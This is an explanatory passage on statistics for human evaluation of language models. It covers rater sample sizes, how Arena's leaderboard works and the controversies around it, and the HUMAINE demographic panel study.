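Often the developer only wants to know which of two models people prefer overall. Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for the number of pairwise comparisons this takes:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, and n is the number of independent ratings, not counting ties, needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If people prefer the new model 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the developer needs about 731 ratings. The developer would need 66 ratings for a win rate of 70% and 26,300 for a win rate of 51%. If raters call a tie in 30% of comparisons, it takes about 1,044 comparisons to get 731 ratings that pick a winner.

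Lee points out that an inconclusive study often had too few ratings, so it isn't evidence that the models are equally good. He recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 ratings to estimate δ. This estimate is rough, because with 50 ratings the margin of error is about 14 points. A pilot win rate of 56% could easily come from a new model that people like less than the old one.

### Forest vs Tree

Lee's formula gives the total number of ratings but not the best way to divide them among items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues studied this question in *Forest vs Tree* (2025), published in 2026 at AAAI, a leading AI conference. They fixed the total number of ratings, N items times K raters per item, and looked for the split that most reliably shows which of two models is better. The forest approach uses many items with few raters each, and the tree approach uses few items with many raters each.

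Collecting enough real ratings to try every split would have cost too much, so they built a simulator and fitted it to existing data:

- Toxicity, with 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters
- DICES, with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people from varied backgrounds rated for safety
- D3code, with 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness
- Jobs, with 2,000 tweets about work and five raters for each

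For each item, the simulator draws the shares of people who would choose each label, say 80% toxic and 20% not toxic. It then draws K human ratings from those shares. Model A's K responses come from the same shares, so A imitates people as well as any model could. Model B's responses come from those shares mixed with random noise. If the noise has a weight of 30% and is 40% toxic for this item, B's share of toxic responses is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. A is better by design, so a good test should detect that.

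The simulator scores both models against the human ratings and repeats this 1,000 times. It also calculates 1,000 scores after mixing the two models' responses at random, which simulates having no difference between them. If leads as large as A's appear in less than 5% of the mixed comparisons, Pandita and colleagues treat the design as reliable, meaning that another team repeating the study should reach the same result.

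They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, up to 500 raters per item, and four ways of scoring. Accuracy measures whether the model's most common label for an item matches the people's most common label. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's share for each label and the people's share. "Wins" counts the items on which one model has a lower total variation than the other. KL divergence also compares shares, but it heavily penalizes models that rarely give a label people often give.

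This table gives the smallest reliable budget when the noise has a weight of 30%, followed by the K with the clearest result at that budget.

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 200) |
| DICES | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) | 1,000 (K = 20) | 1,000 (K = 300) |
| D3code | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) | 2,500 (K = 60) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
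| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 1) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) | 500 (K = 80) | 500 (K = 500) |

Accuracy usually compared the models most reliably with one or two raters per item. The item above, which 80% of people find toxic, helps to explain why. With one rating and one response from each model, A matches the human rater 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and B about 61%. With a hundred of each, the majority answer is "toxic" for the raters and for both models, so A and B are both scored as correct and accuracy no longer distinguishes them on this item. The same budget also covers only a hundredth as many items. In a simulation based on the toxicity data with 2,500 ratings, accuracy put A ahead in 86% of runs with one rater per item, but in only 56% with 25 raters and 23% with 250.

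Total variation depends on the shares, and a single rating cannot show an 80–20 split. With a hundred ratings, the people's share and A's are both near 80% and B's is near 68%, so the difference shows up on most items of this kind.

The very high values of K are somewhat suspect. At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments, and the best design for KL divergence on the third jobs question put all 500 ratings on a single tweet. This works in the simulator because B is noisy on every item. A real model might do well on most topics and badly on one, and eight comments would probably miss that. The table also lists the best K at that budget rather than the lowest that would work. Korn and Welty conclude more cautiously that developers often need more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

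The best number of raters per item (K) also depends on the purpose of the comparison. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best K for total variation was between 1 and 8 on all the datasets in the table. A developer who wants to measure the size of a difference, not just detect it, may do better with more items and fewer raters per item.

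Korn and Welty also suggest that around 1,000 ratings can be enough if the developer splits them well. But the earlier study by Homan and colleagues, which used a similar simulator for numerical ratings, found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item, or at least 25,000 ratings in total, to separate two models by mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's ratings and people's).

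The number of ratings needed depends heavily on how different the models are. When Homan and colleagues doubled the perturbation that made model B worse, the smallest sufficient number of ratings for mean absolute error on the toxicity data fell from 10,000 to 2,000. Doubling it again reduced the number to 500. Two frontier models may be closer to each other than any of these simulated pairs, so 1,000 ratings is not a safe default.

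Homan and colleagues also found that when a comparison counts the items each model wins, adding items helps more than adding ratings per item. If model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12, A wins that item. If extra ratings change A's error to 0.11, A still wins, so the added precision doesn't change the count.

### Raters who judge more than one item

Both simulators treat every rating as independent, as if each rater judged only one item. In practice, most raters judge dozens. A strict rater is strict on all of them, so giving that person more items doesn't average the strictness away.

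Ratings by the same person tend to be correlated, as are the mistakes of AI judges on a panel, so the formula for the effective number of votes also gives the effective number of ratings. Suppose 20 people rate 50 items each, and the correlation between any two ratings by the same person is 0.05. Their 1,000 ratings are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 290, independent ratings. If a test treats all 1,000 as independent, its margin of error will be little more than half as wide as it should be, and a lead that depends on which 20 people happened to be chosen may appear statistically significant.

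A related problem is that several people's ratings of the same item are not independent, and some researchers already allow for this. In *DramaGrow* (2026), a test of AI judges for serial drama, five people each judged the same 231 pairs of texts. The paper treats the 1,155 resulting records as repeated observations of 231 pairs, not as 1,155 independent samples.

In May 2026 the *Forest vs Tree* team published a follow-up that tracks raters across items, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). They sampled from real ratings instead of generating them from a fitted formula. All 123 DICES raters had judged all 350 conversations, so the team could compare an untracked method, which picks new raters for each conversation, with a tracked method, which uses one group's ratings of every conversation in the sample and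 so preserves each person's habits. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, and the tracked method keeps those batches together.

| Data and measure | Untracked raters | Tracked raters |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 ratings, K = 40 | 1,000 ratings, K = 100 |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, K = 40 | 5,000 ratings, K = 40 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 ratings, K = 9 | 1,000 ratings, K = 20 |
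| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, K = 1 | 2,500 ratings, K = 1 |

Mean absolute error here compares the shares of each label, much as total variation does. Its best K rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on toxicity, because a larger group reduces the influence of any one person's habits. For accuracy, the best K stayed the same but the evidence weakened. On DICES, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045, just under the 5% limit. When the team made the two models more alike, accuracy on DICES needed 25,000 ratings with untracked raters, and even 50,000 were not enough with tracked raters.

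The direction of these changes matters more than the exact values of K. The team did not test values of K above 100, so the best value for DICES could be higher. It also did not test values between 10 and 20, so the best value for toxicity could be lower than 20.

To make this correction, a developer needs to know which ratings came from the same person. Many public datasets leave out rater identifiers, and customers of managed labelling firms may have to ask for them.

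### When one rater per item is enough

Repeated ratings are usually a waste if each item has a right answer and raters are right more often than not. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, labeling many items once each is more likely to identify the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers than taking a majority vote on fewer items. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and one label per item was consistently best.

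Suppose each label is right 60% of the time. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap in accuracy between the classifiers to, on average, 0.2 of the true gap (2 × 0.6 − 1). A majority vote of three raters is right 64.8% of the time, which raises this factor to 0.296, or 1.48 times as much. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items helps more, because it cuts the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

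Dorner and Hardt still recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample, to check that raters understand the question and that the expected label is the intended one. Their result can fail if label errors favour the worse classifier, for example because the same misleading wording fools both it and the raters. The result also covers only the ranking of classifiers, so a developer who needs a precise accuracy figure may want several labels per item.

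Another exception is when the items are expensive. Having three experts grade each attempt at a GDPval task is a sensible use of money, because creating a new task costs much more than getting another grade on an existing one.

### What the extra raters cost

For simple items, even large panels are affordable. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, assumes that a rater can make 25 judgements an hour. At that speed, 1,000 ratings take 40 hours and cost $480 at Prolific's recommended minimum pay, before fees. *Qistas* needs about 576 hours of rating because two people have to rate each of 7,200 responses from 12 models. Ten raters per response would take 2,880 hours and cost about $35,000 at the same pay.

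Expert ratings are harder to collect in large numbers. If each comparison takes an hour and each expert earns $100 an hour, 1,000 ratings cost $100,000. A design with a hundred raters per item also needs a hundred different qualified people, so a developer who can find only five suitable cardiologists can't solve the shortage by paying them for more hours.

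## Leaderboards built on votes from volunteers

Arena relies on volunteers instead of paid raters. Its website lets anyone use leading AI models for free and asks them to judge the answers. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026). Paying raters for that many votes would cost about $39 million, assuming 25 votes an hour and Prolific's recommended minimum pay.

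The developers that Arena ranks can also be its customers. Arena has sold evaluations to AI companies and other businesses since September 2025, and its annualized revenue has reached $100 million.

### From a vote to a rank

In an Arena battle, a user types a prompt, two models with hidden names answer it, and the user votes for one answer or calls a tie. Arena ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with one strength for each AI model. Ranking them by share of wins would place a model too high if it had mostly met weak opponents. A tie counts as half a win for each side, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

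Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 10 points only 51.4%. Two models can be ranked even if no one has compared them directly. If X leads Y by 100 points and Y leads Z by 100, the formula gives X a 76% chance of beating Z.

Small leads take a lot of votes to confirm. By Wilson Lee's formula, detecting a 10-point lead takes about 12,700 votes, not counting ties. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena lists a model once its score has settled, after at least 1,000 votes and typically more. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error is about 20 points either way.

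Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score, and in November 2025 it added a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that the intervals allow. Suppose three models score 1,500, 1,490 and 1,470, each plus or minus 8 points. The top two intervals overlap, so both models get a spread of 1 to 2. The third interval lies entirely below the others, so that model's best and worst ranks are both 3.

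Rankings can also go wrong when some models appear in far more battles than others. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. Arena reweights votes to allow for this, and in July 2025 it adopted an improved scheme that gives frequent pairings less weight, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The new scheme widened the confidence intervals, so more models now tie.

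### Real questions from unknown voters

Arena's voters have the advantage of judging answers to their own questions. A user who asks for a packing list for a week in Norway knows what they need, whereas InstructGPT's raters had to guess what somebody else wanted from a prompt. New questions also arrive every day, so developers can't train a model on the whole test in advance, as they could with MMLU.

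Some prompts repeat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 197,000 prompts that Arena had sent to models from the AI company Cohere. Removing duplicates cut the number by about 20%, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025. Arena limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes around 10% of votes.

Little is publicly known about the voters. They come from 150 countries, according to Sacra's market research note *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, and Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards software developers. One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. English made up 56.5% of prompts in January 2025, down from 76.1% in April 2023, while Russian grew from 1% to more than 15%.

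Arena's formula has no term for a voter's age, education or country. The ranking therefore depends on who happens to vote, and more votes from the same mix of people won't change that. A stratified panel, like the one in the HUMAINE study, sets the mix of people in advance.

### Style as an extra term

Arena does correct for one taste that many of its voters share, a liking for long and heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that started the site, describes the method. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in style between the two answers. With length alone, the formula becomes:

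P(A beats B) = σ(sA − sB + γ × z)

Here z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, then rescaled, so it is much larger for answers of 40 and 20 words than for answers of 520 and 500. The fit estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ will be positive, and models that write long answers will get less credit for their wins.

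LMSYS corrected for four features of style, with coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If length was measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer beats an equally good rival 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 points on Arena's scale. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

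The correction can also remove credit that a long answer deserves. A long answer to a maths question may be better because it shows the working, but the regression can't separate useful length from padding. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials.

Arena has since added terms to correct for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. In these, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for how long answers take to load.

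### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which entered Arena's leaderboard in second place. Meta had customised the version on Arena to appeal to human voters, and it was different from the one people could download. According to Surge AI, the customised version answered the question "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but gave no straight answer.

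Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review and added the downloadable version to the site. Arena said in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

Arena also tried correcting its scores for emojis and tone, using an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. With the correction, the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose. A developer that wants a public score before release must now confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

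### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena between January and March 2025, before that launch. They also found 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Arena showed these variants to voters under invented names, and the developer could release whichever scored best. The study covers about 2 million battles and 243 public models. Several of its researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the project after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

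A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. Suppose the variants are all equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what 1,000 votes give. One variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of 27 variants does so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or 46%. On average, the best score is too high by the standard deviation times a factor that depends on the number of variants:

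| Variants tested | Factor | Average error of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model on Arena twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but a developer that can publish the higher score and drop the lower one benefits from that noise.

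Variants usually also differ in quality, so the one with the best score is often a better model. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* mixes this effect with luck. The paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 in another, and these results are hard to reconcile. Arena's objection that the spread between variants in the simulation was arbitrary is fair.

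Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table implies a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation is about 6 points, so the best of 50 scores is about 14 points too high. Arena adds that the bias disappears as new votes come in. If a model gets as many votes after its release as before, the average error halves. But developers usually want to announce a model's rank at launch, when the error is largest.

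The study made several other charges, and Arena has changed some of its rules since.

| Charge in 2025 | Arena's reply | Rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers could test many private variants | Any developer could, under a policy public since March 2024 | The policy now says so explicitly, with no fixed limit |
| Developers could hide their worse scores | New votes soon remove the bias | Scores are "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release, but scores of unreleased variants stay private |
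| OpenAI's and Google's models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, Reka's in 3.3% | The best models appear more often, whoever made them | Chances are typically equal, with more battles for new and leading models |
| Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 models and listed only 47 | It would mark retired models clearly | Arena keeps a public list |

The study and Arena disagreed about open models' share of Arena's data because they defined "open" differently. An earlier version of the study put the share at 8.8%, and Arena put it at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models and leaves out those, such as Llama, whose weights people can download but whose training data or code is not public. In the May 2025 version, the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

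It is less clear whether small developers had the same access in practice. Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it helped OpenAI or xAI test. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

Arena and Singh and colleagues also disagree about how much a developer gains from the prompts it receives through Arena. Singh and colleagues trained one small model with no Arena data and another with 70% Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, the first model had a win rate of 23.5% against Llama 3.1 8B and the second had 49.9%. The second model scored slightly lower on MMLU, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored the Arena-Hard test. The gain may therefore be a different size on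 Arena itself, but there is probably some gain, since the test prompts came from Arena's users.

Retiring models affects the scores of those that remain. Suppose a retired model played most of its battles when users mainly asked for poems, and newer models play theirs when users mainly ask for code. The formula compares the retired model with the newer ones through models that played against both. It gives each model a single strength, even though a model may be much better at poems than at code. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones.

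Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Publishing the private scores would show how much developers gain from choosing among variants.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranked first. Trying every combination of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly.

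Deleting two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of the leaderboard. In both votes, the new leader had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the ranking formula had given them a low probability. Surprising choices have a large effect on a reward model for the same reason.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the two GPT-4 versions were almost level and Huang and colleagues picked the most damaging votes out of more than 57,000. A rank spread would normally show such a pair as tied. But the team also found leaderboards where one model was alone in first place even with confidence intervals taken into account, and deleting a small share of votes ended its sole lead.

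| Votes or games | Deleted to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also includes only six models, so its top two are less likely to be nearly tied.

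Dishonest voters are a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, a user preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Surge sells ratings by people it has vetted, so it benefits if developers stop trusting volunteers' votes.

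Surge's 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. If every comparison has a winner, it is close to the 50% expected if the votes had no connection with Surge's own judgement. Yet the votes as a whole can't be random, because then all models would have nearly the same score, and Arena's scores differ by hundreds of points. The 500 votes may have included many close contests, or voters may consistently reward something that Surge doesn't value. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes or who reviewed them, and it gives no data for its claim that users vote after two seconds.

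Arena's own research partly supports the complaint about accuracy. In July 2026 Arena published a ranking that accounts for factual errors. AI agents with web search checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles, and judged 87% of the claims in ordinary text battles to be true. Models that voters liked were only slightly more likely to be accurate, and Arena calls the two qualities "largely orthogonal". In the new ranking, factual accuracy counts for 25% by default and votes for the rest. Most of the models that voters rank highest lose points as the weight on accuracy increases. The new ranking was optional at launch, and visitors who didn't switch it on saw a leaderboard where a false claim could lower a model's score only if the voter noticed it.

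## The HUMAINE study: ranking models with a demographically balanced panel

Arena knows little about its voters, so nobody can tell how its ranking would change with different voters. Prolific built a leaderboard called HUMAINE to find out, using paid raters from 22 demographic groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method and reports how 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which also supplied the participants.

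The study groups raters within each country by age (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over), ethnicity (four groups per country) and politics (three groups in the US and five parties in the UK). The team recruited similar numbers for every group, so Green supporters gave about as many ratings as Labour supporters. A random sample of 1,000 Britons would contain only about 40 Black people, too few to produce a separate ranking for that group. Recruiting extra people from small groups solves that problem, but the team then has to correct the overall ranking for their overrepresentation.

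### Fifteen minutes with two chatbots

Participants are instructed to choose a topic "relevant to your work, studies, hobbies, or daily life". They type into a single box, and each message goes to two anonymous models, whose answers appear side by side. After at least three turns, they answer five questions about which model was better, four on specific qualities and one on the overall winner, and can choose a tie for each. The median conversation had six turns, and the median session took about 15 minutes.

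Sending the same messages to both models makes the comparison fairer in one way. If one model gives a short answer and the other a long tutorial, a person chatting with each separately would ask different follow-up questions and judge two different conversations. But sharing messages also makes the chat less natural. If someone asks for a dinner recipe, model A might ask about allergies while model B gives a recipe. The next message has to suit both, so A may get little credit for a sensible question.

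The answers stream onto the screen as the models write them, so raters can also see which model is faster. Scale AI's leaderboard corrects for loading times, but HUMAINE's ranking formula has no term for speed.

GPT-4.1 later classified 71.5% of the transcripts as information seeking, 10.5% as personal advice and only 2.4% as technical assistance. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, followed by sport at 8.8%. These figures are approximate at best. The prompt listed 20 subjects, but the results contain 41. GPT-4.1 also rated more than half of the conversations 4 or 5 out of 5 for complexity. The prompt's examples of that level were debugging difficult code and planning a company's entry into South America, and few chats about sport or cooking can be that complex. The ranking uses only the participants' votes, not these labels.

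To choose which models to compare, the team adapted TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for matching players in online games. It estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, then picks the pairs whose result is hardest to predict, because a predictable result, such as the best model beating the worst, would add little information. Each of the 22 groups had its own tournament, but the final analysis pools all the votes.

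Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, monitored the conversations live for one-word messages, repeated text, sudden changes of subject and attempts to manipulate the system. It gave participants feedback when it found a problem, and the team removed those who received three warnings (less than 1.6% of the sample). This catches people who put no effort into the chat, but it would miss someone who chatted properly for ten minutes and then clicked through the five questions without thinking.

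At Prolific's recommended £9 an hour, a 15-minute session pays £2.25. The study collected 119,890 answers, five per comparison, so participant pay for the roughly 24,000 comparisons would be about £54,000. This estimate assumes that the average session was as long as the median one. It leaves out the cost of running the models, the researchers' time and a pilot study, and an outside customer would also have to pay Prolific's fees. Even several times that amount would be small for a frontier developer.

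It is less clear how many different people took part. Participants could do the task once for each group they belonged to and return for later rounds, yet the study has only about 600 more comparisons than participants. Prolific's *Product Updates* reports nearly 27,000 evaluators in December 2025, but *The State of HUMAINE*, also from Prolific, reports 23,707 people in June 2026, although the number of comparisons had more than doubled by then. The earlier totals may include some people more than once.

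Repeat participation should make little difference to the ranking. If participants gave an average of 2.5 ratings each, and ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the 24,000 ratings would provide about as much information as 22,300 independent ones.

### From thirty ratings to four qualities

The four specific questions came from a pilot with 514 people recruited to match the US population. Each person used a different model for each of six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or a trip around Europe. They then rated the experience on 30 measures, including the model's accuracy and cultural awareness.

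Many of these ratings overlap, because someone who finds an answer useful will probably also call it comprehensive. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying qualities, called factors, that could explain why the ratings rise and fall together. In the pilot, four factors each accounted for more variation than a single rating would. When the team tried three or five factors instead, the factors appeared to explain more than 100% of the variation in some ratings, which is impossible.

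The team also tested a theory with five separate qualities, including task effectiveness and reasoning. The estimated correlation between those two was 1.006, slightly above the highest possible value, so participants had in effect treated them as the same thing. After merging the qualities that people did not distinguish, Petrova and colleagues settled on four:

- core task performance and reasoning
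- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness (how smoothly the model handles the conversation)
- trust, ethics and safety

The reported values of Cronbach's alpha are high, between 0.89 and 0.97, for the groups of ratings behind each quality. Alpha measures how closely the ratings in a group correlate, and its maximum is 1. But each group contained six or eight ratings, while the main study asks a single question about each quality, which is bound to be less reliable. A high alpha also doesn't show that the four qualities are distinct, because if people rate everything according to how much they liked the chatbot, every group of ratings will have a high alpha.

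In the June 2026 data, a single factor explained 65% of the variance in the five answers. Prolific calls this a halo effect. It suggests that a model's rank on communication style partly reflects how much people liked the model in general.

### The ranking model

HUMAINE extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and to let a model's strength depend on the rater's groups. For a contest between models A and B, it first calculates A's advantage, η:

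η = (θA − θB) + (1/√3) × (uA − uB)

Here θ is a model's baseline skill and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the rater's age, ethnicity and political group. The chances of the three outcomes are in proportion to these numbers:

A wins : tie : B wins = exp(η) : ν : exp(−η)

The number ν (nu) sets how common ties are. Each of the five questions has its own ν, baseline skills and adjustments.

Suppose A's baseline skill is 0.10 higher than B's, and the rater is a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat whose three adjustments favour A by 0.17 in total. Dividing 0.17 by √3 gives about 0.10, and adding the baseline difference makes η 0.2. If ν is 0.22, the numbers for an A win, a tie and a B win are 1.22, 0.22 and 0.82. Dividing each by their total, 2.26, gives A a 54% chance of winning, a 10% chance of a tie and B a 36% chance of winning. A wins 60% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie.

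| Advantage η | Tie parameter ν | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 21% | 65% | 14% |

The last row has the same advantage as the second, but a tie rate like the one HUMAINE found for trust. A still beats B in 60% of the contests that have a winner, but only about a third of contests have one, so it takes many more comparisons to tell which model is ahead.

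The factor 1/√3 stops the demographic part from growing just because it has three components. Three independent adjustments of similar size have a sum whose standard deviation is about √3 times that of one adjustment. If the team doesn't know a rater's group on one characteristic, the adjustment for that characteristic is zero.

A group's measured preferences partly reflect chance. HUMAINE adjusts for this with partial pooling, which uses all the models at once to estimate how much groups generally differ on each characteristic. If age groups clearly differ on many models, an unusual result in one age group stays mostly unchanged. But suppose a model does six points better than usual with one ethnic group, based on 200 votes. If ethnic groups barely differ across the models, HUMAINE shrinks that six-point difference towards zero.

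The model also assumes, before any votes are included, that group differences are small. The typical adjustment under this assumption is about 0.08, which would turn an even contest into one of 52 to 48. The model estimates larger differences only if the votes support them.

The analysis is Bayesian, so it produces many plausible sets of skills and adjustments instead of a single best one. For each set, the team calculates the points each model would get if it played all the others once, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. With 28 models, the maximum is 27. A model with the chances given above (54% win, 10% tie, 36% loss) against every rival would score about 16. A model's probability of being the best is the share of sets in which it scores highest.

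### Reweighting the panel to match the population

Suppose people under 35 prefer model A to model B by 60 to 40, and everyone else prefers B by 58 to 42. On a website where 70% of voters are under 35, A wins 54.6% of the votes (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 42%). In a pool where 35% of voters are under 35, A wins 48.3% (0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 42%), so B leads even though the preferences within each age group are the same.

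Post-stratification corrects for this by giving each group a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the votes. If the website has 1,000 votes and 35% of the population is under 35, the weights are:

| Group | Votes | Votes for A | Weight | Weighted votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 700 | 420 | 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5 | 210 |
| 35 or over | 300 | 126 | 0.65 / 0.30 = 2.17 | 273 |

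A's weighted total is 483 out of 1,000, or 48.3%, the same as in the pool with the right mix. The correction makes the result less precise because it now depends heavily on 300 people. The 1,000 weighted votes are as informative as about 630 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. The margin of error is then about 4 points, so these votes alone could not confirm that B is ahead.

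HUMAINE does the reweighting inside its ranking model. It averages each AI model's adjustments for the demographic groups, weighted by each group's share of the population, and adds the result to that model's baseline skill. Petrova and colleagues describe the weights as census data, which is puzzling for the political groups because neither country's census records party support. Reweighting also can't correct for who chooses to join a panel.

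### Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place

On the overall question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 came second, followed by a close group of Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

The 95.6% figure is the probability that Gemini is the best model, not how often people preferred it. With enough votes, a model that beats its nearest rival 52 times in 100 will also have a probability close to 100%. VentureBeat reported a "trust score" that rose from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those numbers are probabilities of ranking first on trust, and they can easily mislead because a slight improvement can raise them a great deal when several models are nearly level.

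Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first in HUMAINE but 13th on HELM, a large suite of automatic benchmarks. Petrova and colleagues see this as evidence of a gap between technical accuracy and what people prefer. The gap is plausible, but one model's rank on two lists is weak evidence for it. Ranks depend on which other models are listed, and the paper doesn't compare the two rankings for all the models they share.

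Arena's volunteers apparently also favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro. *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users*, BGR's report on HUMAINE's first results, listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus ahead of ChatGPT on Arena. HUMAINE's top five included no Claude model, so the lists differed below first place. The balanced panel may be the reason, but HUMAINE also differs from Arena in minimum conversation length, monitoring and how it chooses pairs. One way to separate these explanations would be to reweight HUMAINE's votes to match a younger crowd like Arena's and see how much the ranking changes.

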